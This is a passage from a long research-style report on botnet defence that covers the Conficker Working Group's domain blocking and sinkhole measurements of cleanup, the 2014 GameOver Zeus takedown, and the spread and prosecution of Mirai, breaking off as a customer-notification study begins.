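A few researchers began by paying to register Conficker's domain names one at a time. At the end of January 2009 they joined Microsoft, anti-virus companies, Shadowserver and several registries, the companies that manage endings such as .com and .org. ICANN, the body that coordinates the Internet's names and addresses, agreed to waive its registration fees, which it said nobody had asked it to do before. By the time the group announced itself as the Conficker Working Group on 12 February, it had registered every name the worm would try over the next ten days. Microsoft also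 offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's creators.

Conficker's authors responded four days after the announcement with a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C, which researchers identified around the end of February, was a major rewrite. It was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, with endings that belonged to more than 100 countries. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to each other, a form of peer-to-peer control like the one GameOver Zeus later used.

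The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. The vast majority cooperated, but some wanted a court order before they would block a name that already had an owner, and a few said their country's law didn't allow what the group was asking. One accused ICANN of threatening it.

The working group had no official authority. When a name on the list already belonged to somebody, members investigated the website and had it taken down if they couldn't verify that it was legitimate. They made a few mistakes, which they corrected when the owners complained. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and requests from millions of infected machines might have slowed or crashed its website. To prevent this, the airline pointed the name at a sinkhole.

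Many of the working group's members had full-time jobs and did this work at night and on weekends. In March they overlooked two or three domain names (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), and Conficker's creators used the gaps to move nearly a million machines to Conficker C. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," one member wrote. This was too gloomy, because most infected machines still had the older versions, whose domain names the group was still blocking.

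Newspapers and television warned of a possible disaster on 1 April. The group blocked all the names, and nothing happened that day. But about a week later, the worm's authors used the peer-to-peer route to send Conficker C machines one program that sent spam and another that sold fake anti-virus software. This update was set to remove itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group found no sign of later attempts to update the worm, and by April 2010 Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure was calling Conficker a "headless botnet" (Prince, 2010, *Conficker*).

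### The group's own verdict

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, who saw keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet as their biggest success. All but one thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. They saw not cleaning the infected machines as their biggest failure. At least five million machines were still infected, and members who had considered cleanup a goal used phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched".

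The group's members were judging their own work, and it's hard to know what Conficker's operators would have done if the group hadn't intervened. Some members admitted that a determined operator would eventually have found a domain name the group had overlooked. The publicity may also have scared the operators off. The one update that made money got through after the group had blocked every name, because it didn't need any of them. Still, it seems fair to call Conficker largely cut off, because its operators aren't known to have reached the older versions again after March 2009, and those versions were on most of the infected machines.

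Cleanup wasn't a central goal at first. In February some members thought they only had to hold off Conficker's authors until people had patched their computers. Registering domain names took up most of February and March, and the group formed a cleanup subgroup later. One member pointed out that some companies are paid to clean up for a particular Internet provider, but nobody pays to clean up the whole Internet. Others doubted that complete cleanup had ever been realistic.

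To keep the operators cut off, somebody had to keep blocking domain names for as long as the machines stayed infected. Members spoke of burnout, and the most common advice they would have given themselves was to prepare for a longer effort. Some countries' registries eventually stopped blocking names for Conficker C.

### What Conficker was for

Most botnets of the time had an obvious use, such as sending spam. Conficker mostly spread and waited for instructions, so people speculated about who had made it and why. Some researchers suspected a government, though there was little public evidence. Others thought it was a distraction from more profitable malware, or a test of the defenders. The first version avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard, so some analysts guessed that its creators lived in Ukraine and didn't want to break local law. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told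 CyberScoop (2017) that people wrote such programs mainly for notoriety among their peers.

The only large-scale use anyone observed was the update of April 2009. The fake anti-virus program cost $50 to $100. The Rendon Group thought Conficker's creators had probably given a criminal group access to the infected machines, perhaps for rent, which would explain why the update was temporary.

In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people associated with the fake anti-virus business. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the business had taken $72 million from nearly a million buyers. Most of them probably didn't come through Conficker. Only about a million machines had the version that received the program, so nearly every owner would have had to pay to account for all the sales. The arrests show that somebody made money from access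 to the botnet, but not that the sellers wrote the worm. Money is the best-supported motive, though it may not have been the original one.

### Counting machines from a sinkhole

The working group's partial success left researchers with an unusual record, because its sinkholes received connections from most of a very large botnet whose operators had given up. A botnet's size normally depends on both attackers and defenders, but by this time changes in Conficker's size mostly reflected cleanup. Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast that cleanup went.

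The records contained few false alarms because, as *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) explains, the names had no websites behind them and only infected machines had a reason to contact them. But infections were hard to count, because a sinkhole records addresses, not machines. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, so one infected laptop could appear as seven addresses in a week, while a Dutch customer could keep the same address for months. The count could also be too low, because several machines that share a connection can appear as one address.

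The number of addresses recorded can be far higher than the number of infected computers. The sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, while The Rendon Group estimated that between five and thirteen million computers were infected late that year. People close to the data also gave different totals. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, lists more than seven million infected systems in late October 2009. DiMino (2009), writing for Shadowserver in *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, put the size of the botnet at 6.5 million that December.

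Asghari and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the number of different addresses seen each hour. Few machines change address within an hour, so this mostly removes the double counting. The hourly average misses machines that don't connect during a given hour, so it understates the total. But if it misses the same share each week, it still gives the correct rate of decline.

The researchers also corrected for sinkhole failures, which caused sudden drops in the counts, by discarding the tenth of the weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. They dropped India, where providers put many customers behind a single address, and Malaysia, where something seemed to have blocked connections to the sinkholes for months, which left 62 countries.

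### Growth, peak and decline

The curves had a similar shape in every country. Infections rose quickly, levelled off for a while and then slowly declined. Asghari and colleagues described this with two formulas, one for each side of the peak:

before the peak: infected(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: infected(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first formula describes logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that the simple epidemic equation produces. K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the time when infections reach half the ceiling. The second describes exponential decay, in which the number of infections falls by the same percentage every week. H is the height of the peak, t_P is its date, and γ is the weekly decay rate. The formulas fitted well, with R² between 0.95 and 1 in all 62 countries (1 would be a perfect fit).

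The team had first tried epidemic models. A standard one fitted reasonably well, but it assumed that cleaned machines couldn't be reinfected, and reinfection was a serious problem at some companies. In some countries, different combinations of spread and cleanup rates also fitted the data equally well, so the rates couldn't be used to compare countries. The two formulas avoid these problems by describing the curve without modeling spread and cleanup separately. The decay rate is therefore a net figure, in which new infections cancel out some of the cleanup.

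Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the working group had cut off most of the botnet. Conficker didn't need its operators to spread. The patch had been available since 2008, and the arrests came in mid-2011, after the decline had begun, so neither explains the timing. Asghari and colleagues thought the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. In the simple epidemic model, the infected share would then have stayed level, but it fell because people were gradually patching or replacing the computers that Conficker could infect.

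The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. At that rate, e^(−0.009 × 52) = 0.63 of infections remain after a year, a fall of 37%. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the countries with the slowest decline and by more than 50% in those with the fastest.

### Did national cleanup centres help?

Several countries, including Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan and South Korea, had set up centres to speed up cleanup. A typical centre collected sinkhole data, told Internet providers which of their customers had infected machines, and helped those customers remove the program. Germany's ran a call centre and a website with free removal tools.

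Infections should have decayed faster in countries with centres, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign of this. A test comparing decay rates in countries with and without centres gave p = 0.54, meaning that if the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 54% of the time.

The test would probably have shown a large effect, but it could easily have missed a modest improvement because so few countries had a centre. The German centre also opened only in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier.

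Asghari and colleagues considered two explanations. They ruled out the first, that the infected machines were mainly in companies and universities, which the centres didn't focus on, because most were on the networks of ordinary Internet providers. The second was that nobody had acted on the Conficker data. People involved in the German and Dutch schemes said they had passed it on to providers, but the providers may have seen little reason to spend money on a botnet without an operator. Jisc (2014), which runs the network for British universities, switched off its own Conficker monitoring that February because a handful of alerts a day no longer justified the effort.

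Ignoring these machines was riskier than it looked, because a computer that has had Conficker for years is likely to be open to other malware as well. For six weeks in late 2014, the team compared addresses from the Conficker sinkhole with those from the GameOver Zeus sinkhole. About 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Computers changing addresses could have inflated that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap.

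Two North American providers told the team that they did notify customers. Some customers ignored repeated messages, and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines. Both providers had relatively low peaks in infections, as did Finland, which had been notifying people since 2005. These examples are encouraging but too few to show that notification kept the peaks low.

### What did go with infection

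At the peak, the share of broadband subscribers infected ranged from 0.01% in some countries to more than 1% in others. This was partly because some countries had more computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main versions Conficker could infect. The correlation between use of these versions and infection rates was 0.55.

Large differences remained after the team allowed for this. Two national measures accounted for 78% of them: the rate of unlicensed software use, and an index of how developed a country's computing and communications were. With the other measure held constant, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with little. Countries low on the development index had 2.2 times as many as those high on it. Microsoft says it provides security updates for unlicensed copies of Windows, but many people with such copies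 turn updates off because they fear an update will disable the software. This could plausibly explain why countries with more unlicensed software had more infections, although a comparison between countries can't establish it.

These measures explain how bad the outbreak got, but the speed of recovery is harder to explain. How fast infections declined in a country was only weakly correlated (0.26) with how fast people there gave up XP and Vista. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of those systems. So the owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them, and a good part of what looks like cleanup may have been people throwing out old computers.

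### Nearly 15 years to reach a thousand

The median decay rate of 0.009 per week gives an estimate of how long an abandoned worm might last. Infections would halve about every 77 weeks (ln 2 / 0.009) and fall from a million machines to a thousand in about 768 weeks (ln 1000 / 0.009), or nearly 15 years. The same fall would take more than 26 years at the slowest countries' rate of 0.005, and about ten years if infections halved every year.

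Asghari and colleagues put the number of machines still infected at nearly a million when their data ended in September 2014. On the median curve, about 3,200 machines would still have the worm in December 2026, and the total would fall to a thousand in mid-2029.

That is probably too low, because infections decline at different rates in different countries, and the total then falls more slowly than the average rate implies. Suppose half of the million machines were in countries with a rate of 0.005 and half in countries with a rate of 0.013, which still averages 0.009. After 768 weeks, about 10,800 would be left, nearly all in the countries with the lower rate. The same applies within a country if some owners are much less likely than others to clean or replace a machine.

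The projection is difficult to check because dated worldwide sinkhole counts are hard to find after 2014. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, recorded 565 Conficker addresses there in the first quarter of 2019, when the median curve gives about 120,000 machines worldwide. The two figures are compatible, but a count from one city is weak evidence for a worldwide total. Conficker was the third most common botnet on HKCERT's list, but HKCERT didn't name it as a target of its cleanup campaign.

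Other figures are higher but harder to compare. CyberScoop reported in 2017 that Trend Micro had counted more than a million infections, several times the curve's value for that year, but the security company's own tally may not measure the same thing as calls to a sinkhole. DomainTools describes more than 700,000 addresses regularly contacting the sinkholes but gives no date, so the figure can't be placed on the curve.

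### Infections that sinkholes can't detect

Sinkholes miss some of the most stubborn infections. Carhart and Hoff (2026) report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that Conficker is still spreading inside factories and other industrial sites through the same flaw it used in 2008. Both work for Dragos, which sells security services to such sites. Industrial networks often block outgoing connections, which keeps infected machines from reaching a sinkhole. The sinkhole total could therefore fall to zero while the worm was still copying itself.

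The worm typically gets into industrial sites on a USB drive or a visiting technician's laptop. Carhart and Hoff trace a 2016 infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany to removable media. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from a US programme on industrial security, examines the same infection. The computers the worm infects may have been running since the early 2000s. A patch exists, but installing it may require the equipment maker's approval and a shutdown that is possible only once or twice a year. Some contracts forbid any changes to the machines.

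Conficker uses memory and network capacity in such a place, though it can look harmless because it receives no orders. Carhart and Hoff have seen old malware like it make ageing systems unstable enough to disrupt operations. But a hasty cleanup can also interrupt the process the computers control, and may do more harm than the worm. Operators sometimes call Dragos after two or three cleanups have failed, often because somebody has plugged in another infected drive. Carhart and Hoff give operators three choices: clean up immediately, wait for a planned shutdown, or formally accept the risk and leave the worm in place.

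## GameOver Zeus: a criminal network without a central server

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that criminals used from 2011 to 2014 to steal from bank accounts. Unlike Conficker, which kept spreading after its operators had lost control of most of it, GameOver Zeus had operators who constantly repaired and updated it. They had designed it so that infected machines passed orders to one another, which left the police with no central command server to seize.

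### The business

The original Zeus was a program that stole banking passwords, and its makers sold it to anyone who would pay. GameOver Zeus stayed within a small group based mainly in Russia and Ukraine. Much of what is public about the group comes from *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson in Support of Application* (Peterson, 2014), a sworn statement to a US court by the FBI agent who spent two years investigating the group.

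A typical theft began with a spam email. If the recipient opened the attachment, the program recorded what they typed when they visited their bank's website. It could also add questions to the page. If the bank required a one-time code, the operators asked the victim for that too and used it immediately. They sent the money to "money mules", people who had answered emails offering part-time work. The mules kept a share and wired the rest abroad.

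The group preferred business accounts, which hold more money. It redirected the payrolls of several US hospitals, and its largest known transfer took $6,984,672 from a regional bank in Florida. Cole (2014) pointed out in *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* that the victims often had to bear the loss, because small companies' accounts typically lack the legal protection that consumers' accounts have.

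Peterson cited researchers' estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers, a quarter of them in the United States. About 250,000 were active at any one time, with the rest switched off or offline. He put the losses at more than $100 million in the United States alone. That figure is rough and probably too low, because banks struggled to tell GameOver Zeus from other versions of Zeus and victims rarely knew how thieves had got their passwords.

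From about September 2013, the group also used the botnet to install Cryptolocker, which encrypted a computer's files. The group then demanded several hundred dollars to unlock them. A police department in Massachusetts paid $750 to recover its investigative files and seven years of mug shots.

### Why the operators gave up the central server

Central servers had become a liability for criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice (2011) told a court that the government had seized five command servers and numerous domain names belonging to a botnet called Coreflood in April 2011. Security companies were also routinely tracking and blocking the servers behind Zeus. The Zeus operators moved to a peer-to-peer design in September 2011, and Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues think they did so to withstand these efforts (*Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*).

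In the new design, each infected machine kept a list of other infected machines, its peers, and got new settings and new versions of the program from them. The operators picked a few thousand of the more dependable machines as relays, which carried stolen data towards the operators and commands back to the other machines. As a backup, the program generated 1,000 domain names a week, much as Conficker did, and a machine that had run short of peers could use those domains to find more.

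The police could no longer free the infected machines by seizing one server. Seizing a relay achieved little, because the operators could promote another machine to replace it.

### What still had a centre

The peer-to-peer network could deliver orders, but people still had to give them, choose the accounts, recruit the mules and pay the spammers. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) describes an organisation with two leaders, support staff and more than 20 affiliates who ran their own frauds using the botnet. The organisation bought spam and other services from outside suppliers. Peterson thought a botnet of this type could employ 50 or more people.

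The group behind GameOver Zeus coordinated its work through private websites, and the FBI obtained a copy of a server in Britain that hosted two of them. One held a ledger of hundreds of fraudulent transfers, with dates, company names and amounts. Investigators checked some of the entries against bank reports and interviews, and all of those matched. The other site, called Businessclub, had a help-desk ticket system that members used to report faults in the botnet, which support staff then fixed.

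Technical control was also centralized. Shadowserver Foundation's *Gameover Zeus CryptoLocker* (2014) notes that important commands carried a digital signature, so infected machines could check that they came from the operators. It calls GameOver Zeus "a single centralized P2P botnet". The description is fair because one group had the authority to send messages and collected the stolen data on its servers, even though the messages had no central route.

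### Attempts before 2014

Researchers had tried to sinkhole GameOver Zeus before. The operators responded by changing the program, and they could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours. According to Peterson, they had done this many times, sometimes just because someone had published a paper describing a weakness.

In March 2012, Microsoft sued the people behind Zeus under their online nicknames, including "Slavik", and eventually won a permanent injunction ordering them to stop infecting its customers' computers. But Slavik was an unidentified person outside the United States, and the thefts continued.

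The earlier attempts explain why the US government asked for its own court order in secret. Peterson argued that if the operators had learned of the plan in advance, they could have defeated it by quickly changing their servers or their program.

### Cutting three routes at once

The operation began weeks before the US government announced it on 2 June 2014. Caldwell (2014) gives the sequence in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*. On 7 May, Ukrainian police seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. US prosecutors obtained sealed criminal charges on 19 May and civil court orders on 28 May. Early on Friday 30 May, police began seizing servers in several countries, and investigators and security companies spent the weekend taking over the botnet.

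Caldwell said the seizures alone wouldn't have been enough, because criminals can quickly set up servers elsewhere. The defenders had to disable the peer-to-peer connections, the relays and the backup domain names at the same time.

Researchers disrupted the peer-to-peer network by getting infected machines to replace the peers on their lists with sinkholes, servers the defenders controlled, so that updates stopped passing from machine to machine. But Sandee and colleagues explain that the relays could still carry commands. A machine looked for a new relay only when its current one stopped responding, so Internet providers had to help make the relays unreachable. Machines with too few peers turned to the backup domain names. If the operators had still controlled some of those names, the attack on the peer lists would have driven machines back to the operators. Instead, the defenders held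 the names and used them to hand out peer lists that led to the sinkholes.

Controlling 1,000 domain names a week was much easier than controlling the 350,000 a week that the last version of Conficker generated. The effort also had a court's backing, whereas the Conficker Working Group had relied on persuasion. The judge ordered the US-based registries to redirect the names to a substitute server, in effect a sinkhole. But some of the names ended in .ru, Russia's country domain. Addis and Garrick (2014), in *Botnet Takedowns*, a talk given partly by Britain's National Crime Agency, say that the Russian registry blocked registrations of those names, while US court orders required 20 Internet providers to block them as a precaution.

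The civil orders rested on US laws against continuing fraud and the illegal interception of communications. In the criminal case, the same court issued a separate order that let the FBI record the addresses of infected machines and share them with people who could help the owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014) says that investigators never accessed the contents of victims' computers. The takedown itself therefore did not remove the malware from those computers.

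Police from more than ten countries, including Australia, Germany, Japan and Ukraine, took part. Two security companies, Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike, provided much of the technical help, and Shadowserver supplied infrastructure and collected data on the infected machines. Europol's cybercrime centre in The Hague worked the early shift, and the FBI's side worked the late one.

### Cryptolocker's last victims

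Cryptolocker was easier to stop because it had to contact a command server before it could encrypt anything. Police seized its main servers, the courts and registries blocked its domain names, and by Saturday it no longer worked.

Peterson disclosed a drawback of the operation to the court in a footnote. People whose files Cryptolocker had already encrypted would lose contact with its servers and could no longer pay for the key. He expected their number to be small because victims had only 72 hours to pay. The operation would therefore affect only those infected in the preceding three days who wanted to pay and hadn't yet done so.

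### Cleanup and an attempt to rebuild

Caldwell announced that the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers over the weekend. That is more than the 250,000 usually active at one time, but different people's computers would have come online at different times over the three days. In July, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) reported that all or nearly all of the active machines were contacting only the substitute server, and that infections had fallen by 31%.

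At Conficker's median rate of decline, the same fall would have taken about 41 weeks. GameOver Zeus probably shrank faster because it depended on its operators for new victims. The operators infected most machines through spam, usually sent by another botnet, Cutwail, whereas Conficker spread by itself. Internet providers and the public also had a stronger reason to act against a program that emptied bank accounts.

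British authorities told people they had two weeks to clean their computers while the criminals' network was at its weakest. Addis and Garrick report a two-thirds drop in the number of British addresses contacting the sinkhole and a "massive uptake" of anti-virus tools. But when the two weeks ended, thousands of British systems were still infected or at risk, according to International Business Times UK's *Gameover Zeus*. Machines were still contacting the sinkhole late that year, and some were also infected with Conficker.

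Accounts differ on how hard the operators fought back. Caldwell described countermeasures they attempted in real time over the weekend. KrebsOnSecurity (2014), a news site on computer crime, reported that researchers who worked on the takedown were surprised that the operators hadn't resisted. Both could be true if the operators tried for a few days and then gave up, since they seem to have kept a low profile for the next month.

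On 10 July somebody began spamming out a new version of the program. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) reports that this version had gone back to central command servers, which it found through a new list of 1,000 domain names a day. The servers sat behind a botnet rented from a different group. Dell SecureWorks took over one of the new domain names, and 177 infected machines contacted it in twelve hours. That undercounts the new botnet, because other machines may have reached a different name first, but the new botnet was tiny compared with the old one. The operators couldn't recover the old machines, so they had to infect new ones.

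It isn't clear why the operators' first attempt to return left out the peer-to-peer design that had protected them for almost three years. Perhaps it was quicker to build without it, or perhaps they no longer trusted a system that investigators had taken over.

### Evgeniy Bogachev

The FBI identified the group's alleged leader through the group's records. An informant supplied an email address that an administrator of the botnet used, which led to an account with a US company in the name of Evgeniy Bogachev. The IP addresses used to log in to that account also appeared thousands of times in the British server's logs. A grand jury in Pittsburgh charged Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa on Russia's Black Sea coast, with conspiracy, hacking, fraud and money laundering. Peterson called him a leader rather than the leader, and warned that two or more people might have shared the name Slavik.

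In February 2015, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive* offered up to $3 million for information leading to Evgeniy Bogachev's arrest or conviction. The United States sanctioned him in December 2016. International Business Times' *Who Is Evgeniy Bogachev?* reported that he was living openly in Anapa and that people suspected him of ties to Russian intelligence, though the evidence wasn't firm. Sandee and colleagues had found that someone used the botnet to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for intelligence material, which fits the suspicion because such material has no obvious use in bank fraud.

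Bogachev and the reward for him were still on the FBI's most-wanted list in late 2025, according to Cyberwarzone. In November 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Yuriy Rybtsov, an alleged programmer for an earlier Zeus group, was in US custody after an arrest in Italy. Rybtsov was indicted in 2012, so a long delay doesn't rule out an arrest, but Bogachev would probably have to leave Russia first.

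### How other takedowns have fared

The GameOver Zeus takedown is one well-documented success, and people tend to write more about successes than failures. In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to judge takedowns. They searched old network records for other domain names that had pointed to the same computers as the names a takedown had targeted. They checked which of those names malicious programs used. They also ran the programs while making the usual servers seem unavailable, to find out whether the programs had a backup.

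They applied this to three takedowns, of Kelihos, Zeus and a service called 3322.org. Some had worked, while others seemed to have had no significant long-term effect. Three cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the government's own record doesn't help much. In 2017, the U.S. Department of Justice told a court that its earlier operations with substitute servers had each "successfully crippled the botnet", but it was judging its own work, in a request to do the same again to Kelihos, which had already been through a takedown by 2013. The share of takedowns with a lasting effect remains uncertain, and depends on whether "lasting" means that the operators lost those machines or that they never came back.

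The reasons takedowns fail are better established. In some of the cases that Nadji and colleagues examined, the defenders had missed malicious domain names. They also warn that disabling the main servers is futile if the program has a backup list of names that nobody has blocked. Spam fell by about two-thirds when McColo, a hosting company that served criminals, went offline, but it returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, temporarily regained their domain names by bribing a registrar.

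Nadji and colleagues also analysed 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them (93%) through domain names alone. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that few operators had built peer-to-peer botnets like GameOver Zeus, which are harder to develop and manage.

### Can anyone stop a network without a centre?

A botnet without a central server is probably harder to stop. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues found many peer-to-peer botnets far more resilient than centralised ones, because they have no single point of failure. Peterson called GameOver Zeus "impervious to traditional disruption techniques", and cutting it off took a long investigation, courts, Internet providers and police in more than ten countries. The operation succeeded, which shows that at least some such networks can be stopped.

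However, GameOver Zeus was in one way an easy test, because its operators needed a working command channel to make money. Cutting the channel ended the thefts even on machines that were still infected. The same operation would have done less against a program that caused harm without orders or spread without its operators. It also left the group free to build a new botnet, and Caldwell said she fully expected the schemes to re-emerge. Emotet's operators later did come back after a takedown.

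As with Conficker, the defenders had to hold the domain names for as long as machines stayed infected, but their court orders were temporary. Addis and Garrick ended their talk by asking what would happen when the orders expired, and whether the Internet needed a "registrar of last resort" to look after such names.

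## Mirai: device malware that a restart removes and reinfection brings back

In 2016 three young Americans released Mirai, a program that took over security cameras, home routers and digital video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. Restarting a device erased Mirai from it, but other people have kept using Mirai's code ever since. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, a study based on more than four years of data, found that Mirai's variants were still among the dominant families of device malware.

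The usual explanation for Mirai's persistence is constant reinfection. A restarted camera still has the same weak password, its owner never noticed anything wrong, and another infected device soon finds it. This is the reinfection model with a very high cleanup rate and an even higher spread rate. The explanation fits much of what researchers have measured, but two later studies suggest it is incomplete.

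### How Mirai infected a device

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how Mirai spread. Each infected device tried random Internet addresses. If it found another device that offered a remote login, it tried ten combinations of username and password from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. When one worked, the infected device reported the target to the operators' server, and a separate program on the operators' equipment then logged in and installed Mirai. Mirai was only partly a worm in the strict sense, because infected devices found new targets but did not copy Mirai onto them.

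Once installed, Mirai deleted its own file and ran in memory. This helped to hide it but meant that a restart removed it. Mirai also stopped competing malware on the device and closed the service it had come in through, which kept other operators out.

Owners had little reason to notice an infection. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second. The true rate was probably higher, but that is still very little traffic for a home connection. People noticed the Morris worm, by contrast, because it overloaded their computers. Manufacturers had no established way to contact buyers, and many devices had no automatic updates. The devices were far too weak to run a large AI model, but sending junk traffic takes little computing power.

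A vulnerable device didn't stay clean for long. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the Internet, found that Mirai probed the average address about once every ten minutes. About 30,000 infected devices, each trying 200 addresses a second, could produce that rate.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven vulnerable devices with Mirai in a laboratory. Restarting the devices stopped Mirai on all of them. Once they were back on the Internet, Mirai reinfected the router after 1 minute 50 seconds on average, and five of the others after between 5 and 48 minutes. Only the camera stayed clean for the full 48 hours, because it blocked all logins for half an hour after a failed attempt.

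### The growth curve

Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed Mirai's first seven months, mainly from a network telescope, which records the traffic sent to 4.7 million unused Internet addresses. They could recognise Mirai's probes because a number that is normally random always matched the address the probe was going to. They found 116 billion packets with this feature, when chance would have produced about 86.

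Those probes came from 55 million addresses. The team counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour, to avoid the double counting that inflated Conficker's totals. They used other sources to learn what the devices were and who controlled them. They identified device makes from scans of the whole Internet and collected 1,028 samples of the program, partly from honeypots, decoys made to look like vulnerable devices. Records of domain lookups showed which command servers were connected. One of the companies ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the operators' orders to attack.

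Mirai began scanning from a single address on 1 August 2016 and had infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. In September the total varied between 200,000 and 300,000, and Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections. At the end of November the total jumped to a peak of 600,000, after somebody released a variant that exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000.

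The peak was brief, partly because the German provider Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had the flawed routers, updated them remotely soon after the attack. Antonakakis and colleagues think the number of infected devices may have fallen gradually because some routers had to restart before the patch took effect.

The fall from 300,000 to 100,000 was concentrated in certain networks. Telefónica Colombia had 98.5% fewer infected devices in February than in September. It and two other providers accounted for about 30% of the decrease. So many owners in one network are unlikely to have changed their passwords within the same few months, so the team's suggestion that some providers took action themselves is plausible.

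### Why its authors built it

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman wrote Mirai and were 18 to 20 years old when they released it, according to *The Mirai Botnet Architects Are Now Fighting Crime With the FBI* (Dissent, 2018). Jha admitted in a *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) that they wanted to attack business competitors and people they held grudges against, and to make money by renting out the botnet and charging hosting companies for protection from it. White admitted the same motives in a separate *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) and gave up 33 bitcoin of criminal proceeds.

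Neither agreement names the competitors. Journalists linked them to Minecraft, a video game that people often play on servers run by small businesses. If a server keeps going offline, its customers may move to a rival. PBS's *Massive 2016 botnet attack traced to video game grudges* reports that the three apparently hoped to win players for their own server, or customers for a service Jha had started that protected servers from such attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) concluded that Jha and White mainly attacked gaming servers, particularly those for Minecraft.

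Jha mixed extortion with business rivalry from the start. In August 2016, he contacted an American company during an attack on it and demanded payment to stop. He also feuded with other botnet operators and sent their hosting providers fraudulent complaints about them. In September, Mirai hit the KrebsOnSecurity website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average for earlier attacks on the site. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that Jha told a friend a customer had paid for this attack.

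### After the code became public

On 30 September 2016, Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum. His plea agreement dates the posting to autumn 2017, probably by mistake, since the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* dates it to 2016. Jha later admitted that he wanted "plausible deniability" in case the police found the code on his computer. On the forum, however, he wrote that Internet providers had been cleaning up since the attack on KrebsOnSecurity and that the botnet was down to about 300,000 devices, "and dropping", according to ITPro's *Mirai*.

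From then on, arresting the authors could not end Mirai. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of command servers that shared no equipment. Some operators may have run more than one group, but many were clearly competing. They added different passwords to the list, and their programs removed each other from infected devices. They also attacked each other. Of the 484 addresses that had issued attack orders, 47 were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

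One of the newer groups carried out the best-known attack, on 21 October 2016. It overwhelmed Dyn, a company that translated domain names into addresses for other businesses, and people had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services. The targets included Dyn servers that handled PlayStation's domain names, and the same group attacked other gaming companies that day.

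In February 2017 police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom case. Jha, White and Norman pleaded guilty that December, more than a year after they stopped running the original botnet. In the meantime, Jha and Norman infected over 100,000 more devices, mainly for advertising fraud.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* reports that in September 2018 each of the three men was sentenced to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered to pay $127,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for leniency in the *Government’s Motion for Downward Departure* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018) because the three had done well over 1,000 hours of work for the government. They had helped the FBI notify victims of the Kelihos botnet and find criminals who were relaying fraudulent traffic through similar botnets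 of household devices.

The arrests helped investigators, but they couldn't stop Mirai the way the 2014 operation had stopped GameOver Zeus, because by 2017 anyone with modest skills could run a version of Mirai, while one group had controlled all of GameOver Zeus.

### Telling owners to clean their devices

Because Mirai has so many operators, much depends on whether owners clean their devices. Çetin and colleagues found that 87% of the addresses with Mirai infections were in home broadband networks, where the Internet provider knows who the customer is. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they worked with a European provider that had several million customers and randomly divided 123 customers with infected devices into three groups.

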